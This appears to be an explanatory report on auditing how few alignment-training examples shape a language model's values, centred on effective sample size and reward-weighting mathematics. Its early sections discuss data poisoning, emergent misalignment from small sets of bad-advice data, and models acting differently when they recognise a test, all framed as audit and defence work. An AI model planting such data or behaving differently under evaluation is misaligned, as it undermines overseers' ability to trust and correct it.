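# How few training examples end up shaping an aligned model's values

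## What it means for a few examples to shape a model's values

In alignment training, developers teach a language model how to behave, including what to help with, what to advise and what to refuse. This training usually uses many thousands of examples, sometimes millions, and some influence the model more than others. Some methods give a single example far more influence than the rest, and in some experiments a small part of a dataset was enough to change a model's behaviour on many topics. Judging how robust a model's values are, or how easily an outsider could change them by planting data, therefore requires knowing how many examples those values depend on.

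### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining. They run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjust it to predict each next token. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A base model also has leanings. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining has always shaped a model's behaviour before alignment begins.

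Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Training adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss, which here is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model π assigns to the response y after the prompt x. Pretraining uses the same loss, but in SFT developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from it.

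In later stages, people or another AI model compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give every response a score r. The scores predict that a judge will prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty, with its strength set by a number β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

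Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

The data released with Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, give an idea of the scale. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 SFT examples in one of the Olmo 3 sets, of which 1,944,341 remained after cleaning, and about 260,000 preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

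### What one example does to a model

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. For each example (in practice, each small batch), the training program computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

That step changes the model's other answers too. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from a standard approximation of how much. After one step on an example u, the log-probability of some other answer o changes by about

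η · w · ⟨∇ log π(o), ∇ log π(u)⟩

η is the learning rate, or step size, and w is the weight by which training multiplies that example's loss. The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when both are large and point the same way. A positive result makes o more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Ren and colleagues write the formula with w equal to 1 and note that other fine-tuning objectives add up the same terms with their own weights.

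A heavy weight is therefore not enough for a large effect. When the model already gives the target token a probability near 1, the gradient on that token is close to zero, so the weight multiplies almost nothing. An example that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large gradient. Ren and colleagues' work on forgetting distinguishes "collision", in which a few updates conflict strongly with existing behaviour, from "erosion", in which many weak updates add up. A value could presumably shift through either process. The formula also holds for only one small step. Gradients change over thousands of steps, so the formula does not directly give the effect of deleting an example.

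Some training methods weight examples differently by design, and others do so as a side effect. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) recasts RLHF as SFT in which a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward divided by β. With β at 1, three extra points of reward multiply the weight by about twenty. Lambert explains that DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a factor between 0 and 1, which is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In plain SFT, the weights depend on how the software combines the loss across tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes training software that sums the loss, whereas most software averages it. Under a sum, a response of 500 tokens counts about ten times as much as one of 50.

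### What counts as a value

In this report, a model's values are stable tendencies in what it does, recommends and refuses. Researchers measure these tendencies from the model's answers to a specified set of prompts.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", to models at many points in training. They took five answers to each question and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They treated the averages of these likelihoods over a topic as the model's value on it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used 44 prompts, on subjects ranging from a little sister who may have drunk bleach to what the model would do as ruler of the world. They took ten answers to each prompt and counted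 an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The number of training examples that shape a model's values can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a model's stance on immigration may come from thousands of ordinary chat logs, and its advice about bleach from a handful of safety examples.

Defining a model's values by its behaviour leaves things out. Bhatia and colleagues themselves treat values as hidden positions that answers only reveal, and training can change something inside a model that a given set of prompts would miss. For example, *The Value Axis* (2026) reports on 50 models that researchers trained with DPO, each to pick one preferred word from a short list. An internal signal that seems to track how well things are going rose for that word, even in ordinary sentences, and using preferred words in coding answers could reduce the amount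 of explanation. A test of word choice would have missed these effects. Prompts also fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Behaviour cannot settle whether a model holds its values in any deeper sense, but an audit of training data can leave that question open.

The definition lets researchers ask at which stage values appear, and so far the evidence favours SFT. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that Bhatia and colleagues trained, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stances shifted early in SFT, often by a lot. Preference training on two popular datasets then barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same stance. DPO did shift the models' stances when the researchers built pairs whose responses took different ones. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result at a larger scale, with Gemini models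 that had only pretraining and SFT scoring much like the production versions on safety tests. The team does not extend the finding to other model families. Even so, someone who audits only the preference pairs may well miss the data that shaped the model's values.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A person who says that a few examples shape a model's values may mean any of the following.

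- The weight claim: a few examples carry most of the weight in the loss.
- The removal claim: if developers took a few examples out and trained again, the model would change.
- The sufficiency claim: a few examples are enough to produce the change on their own.

The sufficiency claim can be true even when the removal and weight claims are false. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 equally weighted examples. In a hundred nearly identical ones, a user asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous, and the response declines and gives a helpline number. Suppose also that any five of the hundred are enough to teach the model this response, so the sufficiency claim is true. The removal claim is false because the developer can delete up to ninety-five of the hundred and the retrained model will still decline. The weight claim is false because the hundred together carry only one per cent of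 the total weight.

Now suppose that instead of those hundred, the data contain 2,000 examples that teach the model to decline dangerous requests in general, and three that teach it that questions about sleeping-pill doses are dangerous. If the model is retrained without the three, it gives out doses, so the removal claim is true. But a model trained on the three alone would not learn to decline anything, and their share of the weight is 0.03 per cent.

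The weight claim can be true on its own. If the weight of ten of the original 10,000 examples is multiplied by 9,000, those ten carry 90 per cent of the total. But if they all ask for the capital of France, and the model already answers with such certainty that even 9,000 times the gradient is negligible, the model learns nothing from them, so deleting them changes nothing.

Real datasets behave similarly. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random selection of about half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records had near-duplicates in the set. Including a unique record in training lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with only 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers about five times as closely as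 the unique ones, by a standard measure of text overlap. Measuring the effect of each near-duplicate separately therefore understates what the group taught. The experiment concerns memorised text, not values, but a deletion test on values would run into the same problem.

Paulo and colleagues found a comparable gap in behaviour. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned. (Researchers call this spread from narrow bad data to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.) Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the rate, yet training on only a random 5%, about 295 examples, produced a rate at least as high as the full set did.

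Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* gives the clearest example of how a deletion test can miss training examples that are enough to pass on a trait. The team trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data. The model learned to doubt that the year was 2026 when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on the original Olmo responses. The team then mixed the two sets of responses. Using Gemini responses on just the 734 prompts where a date came up was enough to pass on the habit, and using Olmo responses on those prompts, with Gemini responses everywhere else, eliminated it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining Gemini responses made up for their absence.

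In other cases, removing the examples does matter, even though they are a tiny share of the training data. Sencar and colleagues added 2,782 examples, which seven experts in Islamic thought had curated over a year, to an SFT set of about 2.94 million, or 0.1% of the total. Three senior experts then compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the model with the added examples in 51.3% of judgments and the model without them in 14.4%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the three had led the teams that wrote the data and agreed poorly on individual prompts, but each preferred the model with the added examples overall. The comparison supports the claim that removing all 2,782 examples would matter, but it doesn't show whether a hundred of them would have done as well, or whether they would work without the other 2.9 million.

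For that reason, the phrase "on their own" needs care. The 295 examples of bad advice made up all of the fine-tuning data, while the 734 date prompts were mixed with more than 9,000 others. A claim that a small set of examples is enough has to include what else the model was trained on.

### The order of an audit

An auditor first chooses a fixed set of prompts to measure the value in question. The auditor then moves roughly from steps that take few resources to steps that take many, and from describing the data to acting on it.

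1. Count the weights. A training program can log them at little cost, and the effective sample size turns them into one figure, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance. This settles the weight claim and neither of the others.

2. Estimate influence, meaning how much a chosen behaviour would change if the developer added, removed or reweighted one example. Methods of data attribution do this without a new training run for every example. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the task as predicting a model's behaviour from the choice of training data.

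3. Retrain without the examples that rank highest, and compare the result with random removals of the same size. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) treats attribution scores as supporting evidence and retraining as the evidence that the data had consequences. Cost is the reason for estimating first. Two runs on the same data can give noticeably different models, and according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) the number of runs needed for one example grows with the inverse square of the error an auditor will accept. Half the error takes four times the runs. Paulo and colleagues used 12 for each filtering test.

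4. Train on small sets, both alone and mixed into ordinary data. The auditor should do this even if removal changed nothing, because a hundred interchangeable examples would pass every removal test short of deleting nearly all of them.

5. Assess exposure to poisoning, that is, to examples that someone plants in order to change the model's behaviour. An attacker adds data and has no need to remove any, so the small-set results bear on this most directly. The weights matter too if an attacker can write examples that score highly.

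6. Decide on remedies. A cap on the weights helps when a few examples dominate the loss, and does nothing about five ordinary examples that suffice at equal weight. Nor does a list of influential examples double as a shopping list: *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that mattered most in a model's past need not be the right ones to train on next.

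## Counting the examples that carry the weight

An audit begins by reducing the logged weights to one figure, the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when one example holds all the weight. Only relative sizes matter, so doubling every weight leaves the result unchanged. The formula assumes that no weight is negative. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys in which some respondents count more than others.

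### Where the formula comes from

A training update is an average of gradients. If the examples' gradients for a single parameter are independent draws with variance s², the average of m equally weighted draws has variance s²/m. The weighted average Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ has variance s² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², because the variances of independent terms add and each weight is squared. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size (ESS), (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². An update from 10,000 examples with an ESS of 50 is therefore as noisy as an equally weighted average of 50 examples, and another 10,000 examples from the same source could push the model in a noticeably different direction.

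This derivation treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the gradients. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) puts a question mark beside "fixed" because in practice each weight depends on the same draw as the quantity it multiplies. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language-model gradients and states the condition as weak correlation between weights and gradients.

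Alignment training may well break that condition. If a reward model favours polite refusals, they get the heavy weights, and their gradients probably resemble each other. The variance depends on the average of w²(g − ḡ)², where ḡ is the weighted mean gradient, but the ESS replaces this with the average of w² times the ordinary variance of g. The ESS therefore overstates the noise when the gradients of the heavily weighted examples all point in much the same direction as ḡ, and understates it when they point in unusual directions.

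*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) suggests a partial repair by putting the quantity of interest into the formula. For training, that would mean multiplying each example's weight by the size of its gradient before counting, which would also stop a heavy example with a negligible gradient from dominating the count.

### Five responses

Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted training often set each weight to exp(A/β), where A is the advantage (how much better a response scored than expected for its prompt) and β is the temperature. At β = 1, five responses with advantages 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. The weights add up to 85.8 and their squares to 3,447, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 85.8² / 3,447, or about 2.1.

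| β | Shares of the weight, from lowest to highest advantage | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6%, 10%, 16%, 26%, 43% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1%, 3%, 9%, 23%, 64% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.03%, 0.2%, 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.5% | 1.3 |

At β = 0.5 the update is close to plain fine-tuning on the best response alone.

### Normally distributed advantages

For a large dataset, a developer can predict the ESS before training from the spread of the advantages. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average weight is then exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the average squared weight is exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

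ESS/n ≈ exp(−σ²/β²)

The mean cancels, so the share depends only on the ratio σ/β. Halving β cuts the share to its fourth power, for example from 37% to 1.8%. The table applies the formula to 10,000 examples. Its last two columns show where the formula stops working.

| σ/β | Predicted ESS | Advantage that contributes most to the squared weights | Examples expected above that point |
|---|---|---|---|
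| 0.5 | 7,788 | 1 standard deviation above the mean | 1,587 |
| 1 | 3,679 | 2 standard deviations | 228 |
| 2 | 183 | 4 standard deviations | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 6 standard deviations | 0.00001 |

The average squared weight comes mostly from examples about 2σ/β standard deviations above the mean. At σ/β = 3, that is six standard deviations, and a set of 10,000 has practically no chance of containing such an example. The predicted ESS of about one is therefore wrong for almost any real set of that size. An estimate based on the typical sizes of the largest draws gives an ESS of a few dozen, with the top example holding roughly an eighth of the weight. Even at σ/β = 2, a typical set has an ESS closer to 300 than to the predicted 183.

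The higher figures are fragile, though. If a developer at σ/β = 3 added one example six standard deviations above the mean, that example would take about 99% of the total weight. The formula is most useful as a warning when a developer is choosing β. After training, the logged weights are a better guide, because real advantages may not follow a normal curve in the far tail, where the formula is most sensitive.

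### How far reweighting can move a model

In importance sampling, statisticians estimate an average under one distribution, p, using samples from another, q. They weight each sample by p/q and take the weighted average. In reweighted training, q is the distribution that produced the responses, and p is the distribution that the weighted responses represent.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the distance between the two as the average of (p/q)² under q, minus 1. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that

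ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²)

Weighting normally distributed advantages by exp(A/β) shifts their distribution up by σ/β standard deviations without changing its width. For the original and shifted distributions, 1 + χ² equals exp(σ²/β²), which again gives the formula above.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect this to learning. They study models trained on weighted data, where p and q differ only in their inputs and the weights are exact. They bound how far a model's error under p can exceed its weighted training error. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of ESS/n, so losing three quarters of the ESS doubles it.

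The other common distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) under p, in nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) draws. The reason is fairly intuitive. Outcomes typical of p have a ratio p/q of around exp(KL), so they turn up only about once in exp(KL) draws from q. With n = exp(KL + t) draws, the expected error is at most a constant times

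e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log(p/q) > KL + t/2)

where P is the probability under p. The bound shrinks as t grows, provided log(p/q) stays close to its average. With exp(KL − t) draws, under the same condition, the method probably fails even to estimate the constant 1. The theorem describes how the need for data grows and is too loose to set a budget. Owen worked out that a 95% guarantee of fair accuracy would take 6.55 trillion times exp(KL) draws.

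The KL and chi-squared criteria can give quite different sample sizes. For normal advantages the KL divergence is σ²/2β², so at σ/β = 3 the KL criterion requires about 90 draws, while the chi-squared criterion, 1 + χ², requires about 8,100. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance criteria often demand far more data than good estimates need. But Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that the two criteria grow at the same rate for the rare events they studied. The chi-squared criterion is always at least as strict as the KL criterion. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that the effective sample size (ESS) of stored language-model data is at most n/exp(KL).

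A method that only reweights fixed data can shift the data distribution only a limited distance. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves that weights on n examples can be at most log n nats from equal weighting, and that they reach this limit only when one example has all the weight. More generally, the distance is at most log(n/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size. With 10,000 examples, a developer who wants to keep an ESS of 1,000 can move the distribution by at most 2.3 nats. Keeping an ESS of 100 allows up to 4.6 nats, and the absolute limit is 9.2.

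Language models easily exceed such distances. If a new model makes each token of its 500-token responses about 2% more probable, on average, than the old model did, the two are 10 nats apart. Doubling the dataset adds only 0.7 nats to the limit. Generating fresh responses from the updated model works better, because the new responses start with equal weights. The limit applies only to the weighted data, so the model itself can drift further if developers train it for many passes on the few examples that remain.

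*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman et al., 2019) describes this problem at Microsoft, where a team trained new versions of a support bot on logs from old ones. In the paper's example, the old bot chooses among 20 actions, taking its preferred one 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. If a new version agrees with that preference half the time and otherwise acts at random, it has to learn about its other choices from actions that the old bot took only once in 200 times each, and the effective sample size (ESS) falls to a hundredth of n, the number of logged examples. Penalizing new versions for moving away from the old bot raised the team's ESS as much as fivefold, with little effect on the average reward.

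The effective sample size can shrink even more with medical data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients to judge a treatment policy that differed from what doctors had done. It reports that after weighting, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients.

### Choosing what to count

Developers compute the ESS over different units. Huang and colleagues compute it for each small batch, and found that a collapsing ESS predicts training collapse. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) computes it among the responses to a single prompt. Karampatziakis and colleagues applied it to logged datasets. *PipelineRL* (2025) divides the ESS by n, so that data newly sampled from the current model score exactly 1.

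ESS can give a misleading picture when measured per batch instead of over the whole dataset. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples have a weight of 1,000, the rest have a weight of 1, and training takes them in 100 batches of 100. The ESS over the whole dataset is about 121. If the heavy examples all fall into one batch, every batch has a perfect ESS of 100, and an auditor who looks only at batches misses the concentration. If one falls into each batch, every batch has an ESS of about 1.2, which suggests that almost no examples count, although a hundred do. Some software also rescales the weights in each batch to a fixed total. That would remove the concentration in the first case but not the second, so the log should record the weights after any rescaling.

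The effective sample size (ESS) can differ even more between tokens and whole responses. Many methods weight by the importance ratio, which is the probability of a response under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ESS of the token weights is then 99% of the actual sample size. Over 500 tokens the variances add up to 5, so the ESS of the whole-response weights is only exp(−5), or 0.7%, of the actual sample size. In large samples, a theorem of Maia Polo and Vicente implies that the ESS share for whole responses cannot exceed the share for their opening parts.

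An auditor should calculate the effective sample size (ESS) from whichever ratio the program multiplies by. Even if that is the token ratio, counting tokens can overstate how much data there is. Twenty responses of 500 tokens each contain 10,000 tokens, so the ESS could be 9,900 even though there are only twenty responses. Length also matters in software that sums the loss over tokens, because longer responses get more weight. If half the responses have 500 tokens and half have 50, the ESS over responses is about 60% of the number of responses.

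An auditor can also look at the largest single share of the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend testing whether it falls below a threshold such as 1%. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, mention the reciprocal of this share as an alternative to the ESS, because it also ranges from 1 to n. Both measures show a problem in one of Owen's examples. He simulated a software project 10,000 times to estimate the chance that it would take more than 70 days. The ESS was 4.9, and one simulation held 43% of the weight.

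Counts of the examples that carry the weight can also disagree. Suppose one of 10,000 examples holds 10% of the weight and the rest share the remainder equally. The reciprocal of the largest share is 10, and the effective sample size (ESS) is 99. Sanz-Alonso proposes a third count, n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of the weights from equal weighting, which is about 5,500 here. All three are correct, but the first two are low because one example matters so much, while the third is high because the remaining 90% is spread so widely. No single number captures both, so the shares held by the top 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples are worth reporting too.

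### When the count looks healthy and is wrong

The most serious failure occurs when the sample misses the rare examples with large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a simple case. Let q be uniform over a million outcomes, and let p put slightly more than half its probability on one of them and spread the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 10,000 draws from q has about a 1% chance of including the special outcome. Without it, all the weights are equal, so the ESS is 10,000, the maximum, and the largest share is 0.01%, even though the sample is missing the outcome that makes up half of p. If the sample does include that outcome, it has 99% of the weight and the ESS falls to 1.02.

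The same thing can happen in less contrived settings. Sanz-Alonso used simulation to estimate how many draws the chi-squared criterion requires when p is a normal curve shifted away from q. Normally distributed advantages produce the same kind of shift. With 100 million simulated draws, he reported round figures of 1,000 for a shift of three standard deviations and 10,000 for three and a half. The exact formula gives about 6,700 and 170,000. Elvira and colleagues tested shifts of up to three standard deviations and found that the measured ESS was always higher than the true ESS, and more so for larger shifts.

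If the log contains every weight used in a run, the ESS describes exactly how concentrated those weights were. The ESS is only an estimate when an auditor reads part of the log or wants to predict the next run. Suppose ten of 10,000 examples each have 9,000 times the ordinary weight, so that together they carry 90% of the total. The true ESS is 12. An auditor who checks 100 examples at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten and calculating an ESS of 100, the highest possible for a sample of that size.

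A low effective sample size (ESS) is better evidence than a high one, though neither is conclusive. Elvira and Martino describe a low ESS as a symptom of malfunction. But in one example from Elvira and colleagues, where q was wider than p, the measured ESS was sometimes lower than the true one.

Copies can also inflate the count. Some developers draw examples in proportion to their weights and then train on the draws with equal weights. Elvira and colleagues point out that the ESS then equals n, even if every draw is the same example. A thousand draws from the five responses above, at β = 1, would contain about 640 copies of the best one and have an ESS of 1,000. Merging the copies before counting brings the ESS back to about 2.1. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because the formula uses only the weights, not the content of the examples.

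A dataset can have a high effective sample size (ESS) overall and still contain very little on a particular value. If 10,000 examples have equal weights and three of them concern sleeping-pill doses, the ESS is 10,000 for the dataset and 3 for that topic. An auditor who cares about one value should therefore also compute the ESS over the examples relevant to it. Even then, equally weighted examples can differ in influence.

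## Setting the temperature in reward-weighted and advantage-weighted training

When developers weight examples by exp(A/β), a lower temperature β concentrates the weight on fewer examples. The exponential comes from an optimisation problem in which β scales the penalty for moving away from the old model.

### Where the exponential weight comes from

Suppose an old model π_old has written responses to a prompt x, and each response y has an advantage A(x, y). The developer wants a new model π with the highest possible average advantage. The scores are only trustworthy for the kind of response that the old model writes, so the developer also requires the new model to stay within ε nats of the old one, measured by KL divergence. The usual way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty and maximise

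E_π[A] − β · KL(π ‖ π_old)

where E_π is the average over responses from π. A tighter limit corresponds to a larger β. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · exp(A(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(A/β) over the old model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The best new model is therefore the old model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(A/β) and divided by Z(x).

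At this point π* is only a formula. To get a working model, the developer trains a network π_θ to imitate it by minimising KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Apart from a constant, this is the average over the old model's responses of

−[exp(A(x, y)/β) / Z(x)] · log π_θ(y | x)

This is the ordinary SFT loss multiplied by a weight, and the developer can compute it from responses that already exist.

Many methods leave out Z(x), which scales all the weights for one prompt equally. Without it, prompts on which a few responses scored far above the rest get more total weight. This would be harmless if the network could fit every prompt separately, but a real network shares its parameters among prompts.

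### What a baseline changes

Researchers used these weights to control robots before anyone applied them to language models. In reward-weighted regression (Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal, 2007), each action gets the weight exp(R/β), where R is the total reward that followed it. Relative entropy policy search (2010) derives similar weights from a limit on KL divergence. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reward with the advantage, which is R minus a baseline. The baseline predicts the reward that earlier versions of the controller would have earned from the same situation. The method also keeps training on data from earlier rounds, which reward-weighted regression normally discards.

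Subtracting the same number from every reward rescales all the weights equally, so it changes neither their shares nor the effective sample size (ESS).

A baseline that differs by prompt can greatly change the weights. Suppose two responses to a request for a recipe have rewards of 8 and 9, two responses to a question about sleeping pills have rewards of 2 and 4, and β is 1. Weighting by exp(R/β) gives the sleeping-pill prompt 0.6% of the total weight. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's average reward, the sleeping-pill prompt's share rises to 58%. Dividing by an estimate of Z(x) for each prompt instead gives the two prompts exactly equal weight.

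Subtracting a baseline for each prompt matters for values because a reward model may well give low scores to every answer on a sensitive topic, for example because refusals seem unhelpful. Without the baseline, even the best of those answers would get almost no weight. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ within prompts, and the prompts' averages have standard deviation τ, omitting the baseline cuts the effective sample size (ESS) from n · exp(−σ²/β²) to n · exp(−(σ² + τ²)/β²).

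When Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from their method, performance on simulated control tasks fell noticeably. Reward-weighted regression did much worse still. On a task where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, its return was 1,400, compared with 9,136 for the full method. The full method also reuses old data and estimates returns with less noise, so this gap overstates what the baseline contributes.

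### Choosing β for a target effective sample size

For normally distributed advantages, ESS/n ≈ exp(−σ²/β²). Solving for β gives

β = σ / √ln(n/ESS)

The KL divergence between π* and the old model is then σ²/2β², or half of ln(n/ESS). For 10,000 examples:

| Target ESS | β | KL divergence from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3.1σ | 0.05 nats |
| 5,000 | 1.2σ | 0.35 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.66σ | 1.15 nats |

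The formula is only a starting point. For the five responses with advantages of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose standard deviation is 1.41, it gives β = 1.98 for a target ESS of 3. The actual ESS at that setting is about 3.5, because these advantages are spread evenly and have no long tail. Reaching an ESS of 3 requires β = 1.58. Real scores may have longer tails than a normal curve, and the actual ESS can then fall below the target.

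A developer can avoid the problem by computing the ESS from the actual advantages and adjusting β until it matches the target, which is easy because the ESS never falls when β rises. The search takes a fraction of a second once the responses have scores, so there is little reason to rely on the formula alone.

Another option is to fix the KL limit ε and derive β from it. Under the normal assumption, β = σ/√(2ε) and the ESS is n · exp(−2ε), so a limit of half a nat gives an ESS of 37% of n. Earlier methods adjusted β this way during training, according to Peng and colleagues, who found that a fixed β was simpler and also worked.

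A fixed β and a KL limit behave differently when the spread of the advantages, σ, changes. Suppose σ falls from 1 to 0.2 during training because the model's responses become more alike. With β fixed at 0.66, the ESS of 10,000 examples rises from about 1,000 to about 9,100, and the weights no longer differ much between examples. A KL limit would lower β to 0.13 and keep the ESS near 1,000. This is useful if the remaining differences in score are real. If they are mostly noise in the reward model, the KL limit concentrates weight on examples that scored well by chance, so the fixed β is safer.

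Neither rule specifies what ESS to aim for. Peng and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that too little data is harmful. They varied the number of recent samples available for training from 5,000 to 500,000. The smaller sets sometimes made training unstable, possibly because the controller overfitted to them. The larger sets made training steadier but could slow it down.

### What a cap on the weights does

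Peng and colleagues found that exponential weights occasionally became so large that the gradients exploded, so they capped the weights at 20. They set β to 0.05 in all their experiments, so the weight, exp(A/0.05), reaches the cap at an advantage A of 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. Any larger advantage, even 5, gets the same weight. An advantage of −0.15 gets a weight of about 0.05, which is 1/400 of the cap.

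The spread of the advantages determines whether this is a mild precaution or a different training rule. The table assumes that the advantages are normally distributed around zero in a very large dataset.

| Standard deviation of the advantages | Examples at the cap | ESS/n without the cap | ESS/n with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 37% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.15 | 16% | 0.01% | 33% |
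| 1 | 44% | practically 0 | 47% |

In the first row, the cap has little effect. In the last row, 44% of the examples have the full weight of 20, another 44% have a weight below 0.05, and 12% lie in between. This is close to keeping every example with an advantage above 0.15 and discarding the rest. Lowering β further would barely change the ESS, since the cap determines it.

An auditor can use a log of capped weights for a simple check. The ESS is at least the total weight divided by the cap, so it can't be smaller than the number of examples at the cap. The cap alone doesn't guarantee a high ESS, because it sets no minimum for the other weights. If one example reaches the cap of 20 and the other 9,999 have an advantage of −0.35, the ESS is about 2.

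Capping stops the model from learning which of the capped responses is best. Du and colleagues object to clipping in general for this reason, but their example doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. They compare two responses with rewards of 100 and 99. Exponential weights at β = 1 split the weight 73% to 27%, whereas a method that clips importance ratios splits it almost evenly. The nearly even split comes from making the weights proportional to the reward, not from the clipping. Subtracting a baseline of 98 would change those weights to 2 and 1. The objection applies better to a cap on exp(A/β), which erases differences above the threshold.

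### Sampling by weight and picking the best response

Drawing examples in proportion to their weights and training on the draws equally gives the same average gradient as a weighted loss, and it concentrates training on a few examples just as much. Suppose 10,000 examples have normally distributed advantages and the temperature β is half their standard deviation, so that the effective sample size (ESS) is typically about 300. Then 10,000 draws will include about 2,700 different examples, and the one with the highest weight will appear nearly 300 times.

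Sampling examples in proportion to their weights usually makes training steadier than multiplying the loss by those weights. A weighted loss multiplies the top example's gradient by nearly 300 in a single step, far beyond the range where a small-step approximation holds. Sampling spreads the same weight over hundreds of ordinary steps, and the gradient, recomputed at each step, shrinks once the model has learned the response.

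If a program samples examples in proportion to exp(A/β) and also multiplies their loss by exp(A/β), it applies the weight twice. The effective weight is then exp(2A/β), as if the developer had halved β. An auditor who reads only the loss weights in the log would miss this.

As β approaches zero, all of a prompt's weight moves to its highest-scoring response. Training then amounts to best-of-n selection, in which the developer samples n responses to each prompt and fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. This holds only if each prompt's weights are normalised separately. Otherwise, all the weight goes to the response with the highest advantage in the whole dataset.

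Best-of-n keeps only one response per prompt, but its overall effect can be fairly mild. With 1,000 prompts and four responses each, the ESS is 1,000 out of 4,000. Every prompt has the same weight, so a reward model that favours some topics cannot shift weight towards them. If no scores tie, the KL divergence of the chosen responses' distribution from the old model's is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 4 that is 0.64 nats, about the same as exponential weights produce at β = 0.9σ when advantages are normally distributed. For n = 64 it is still only 3.2 nats.

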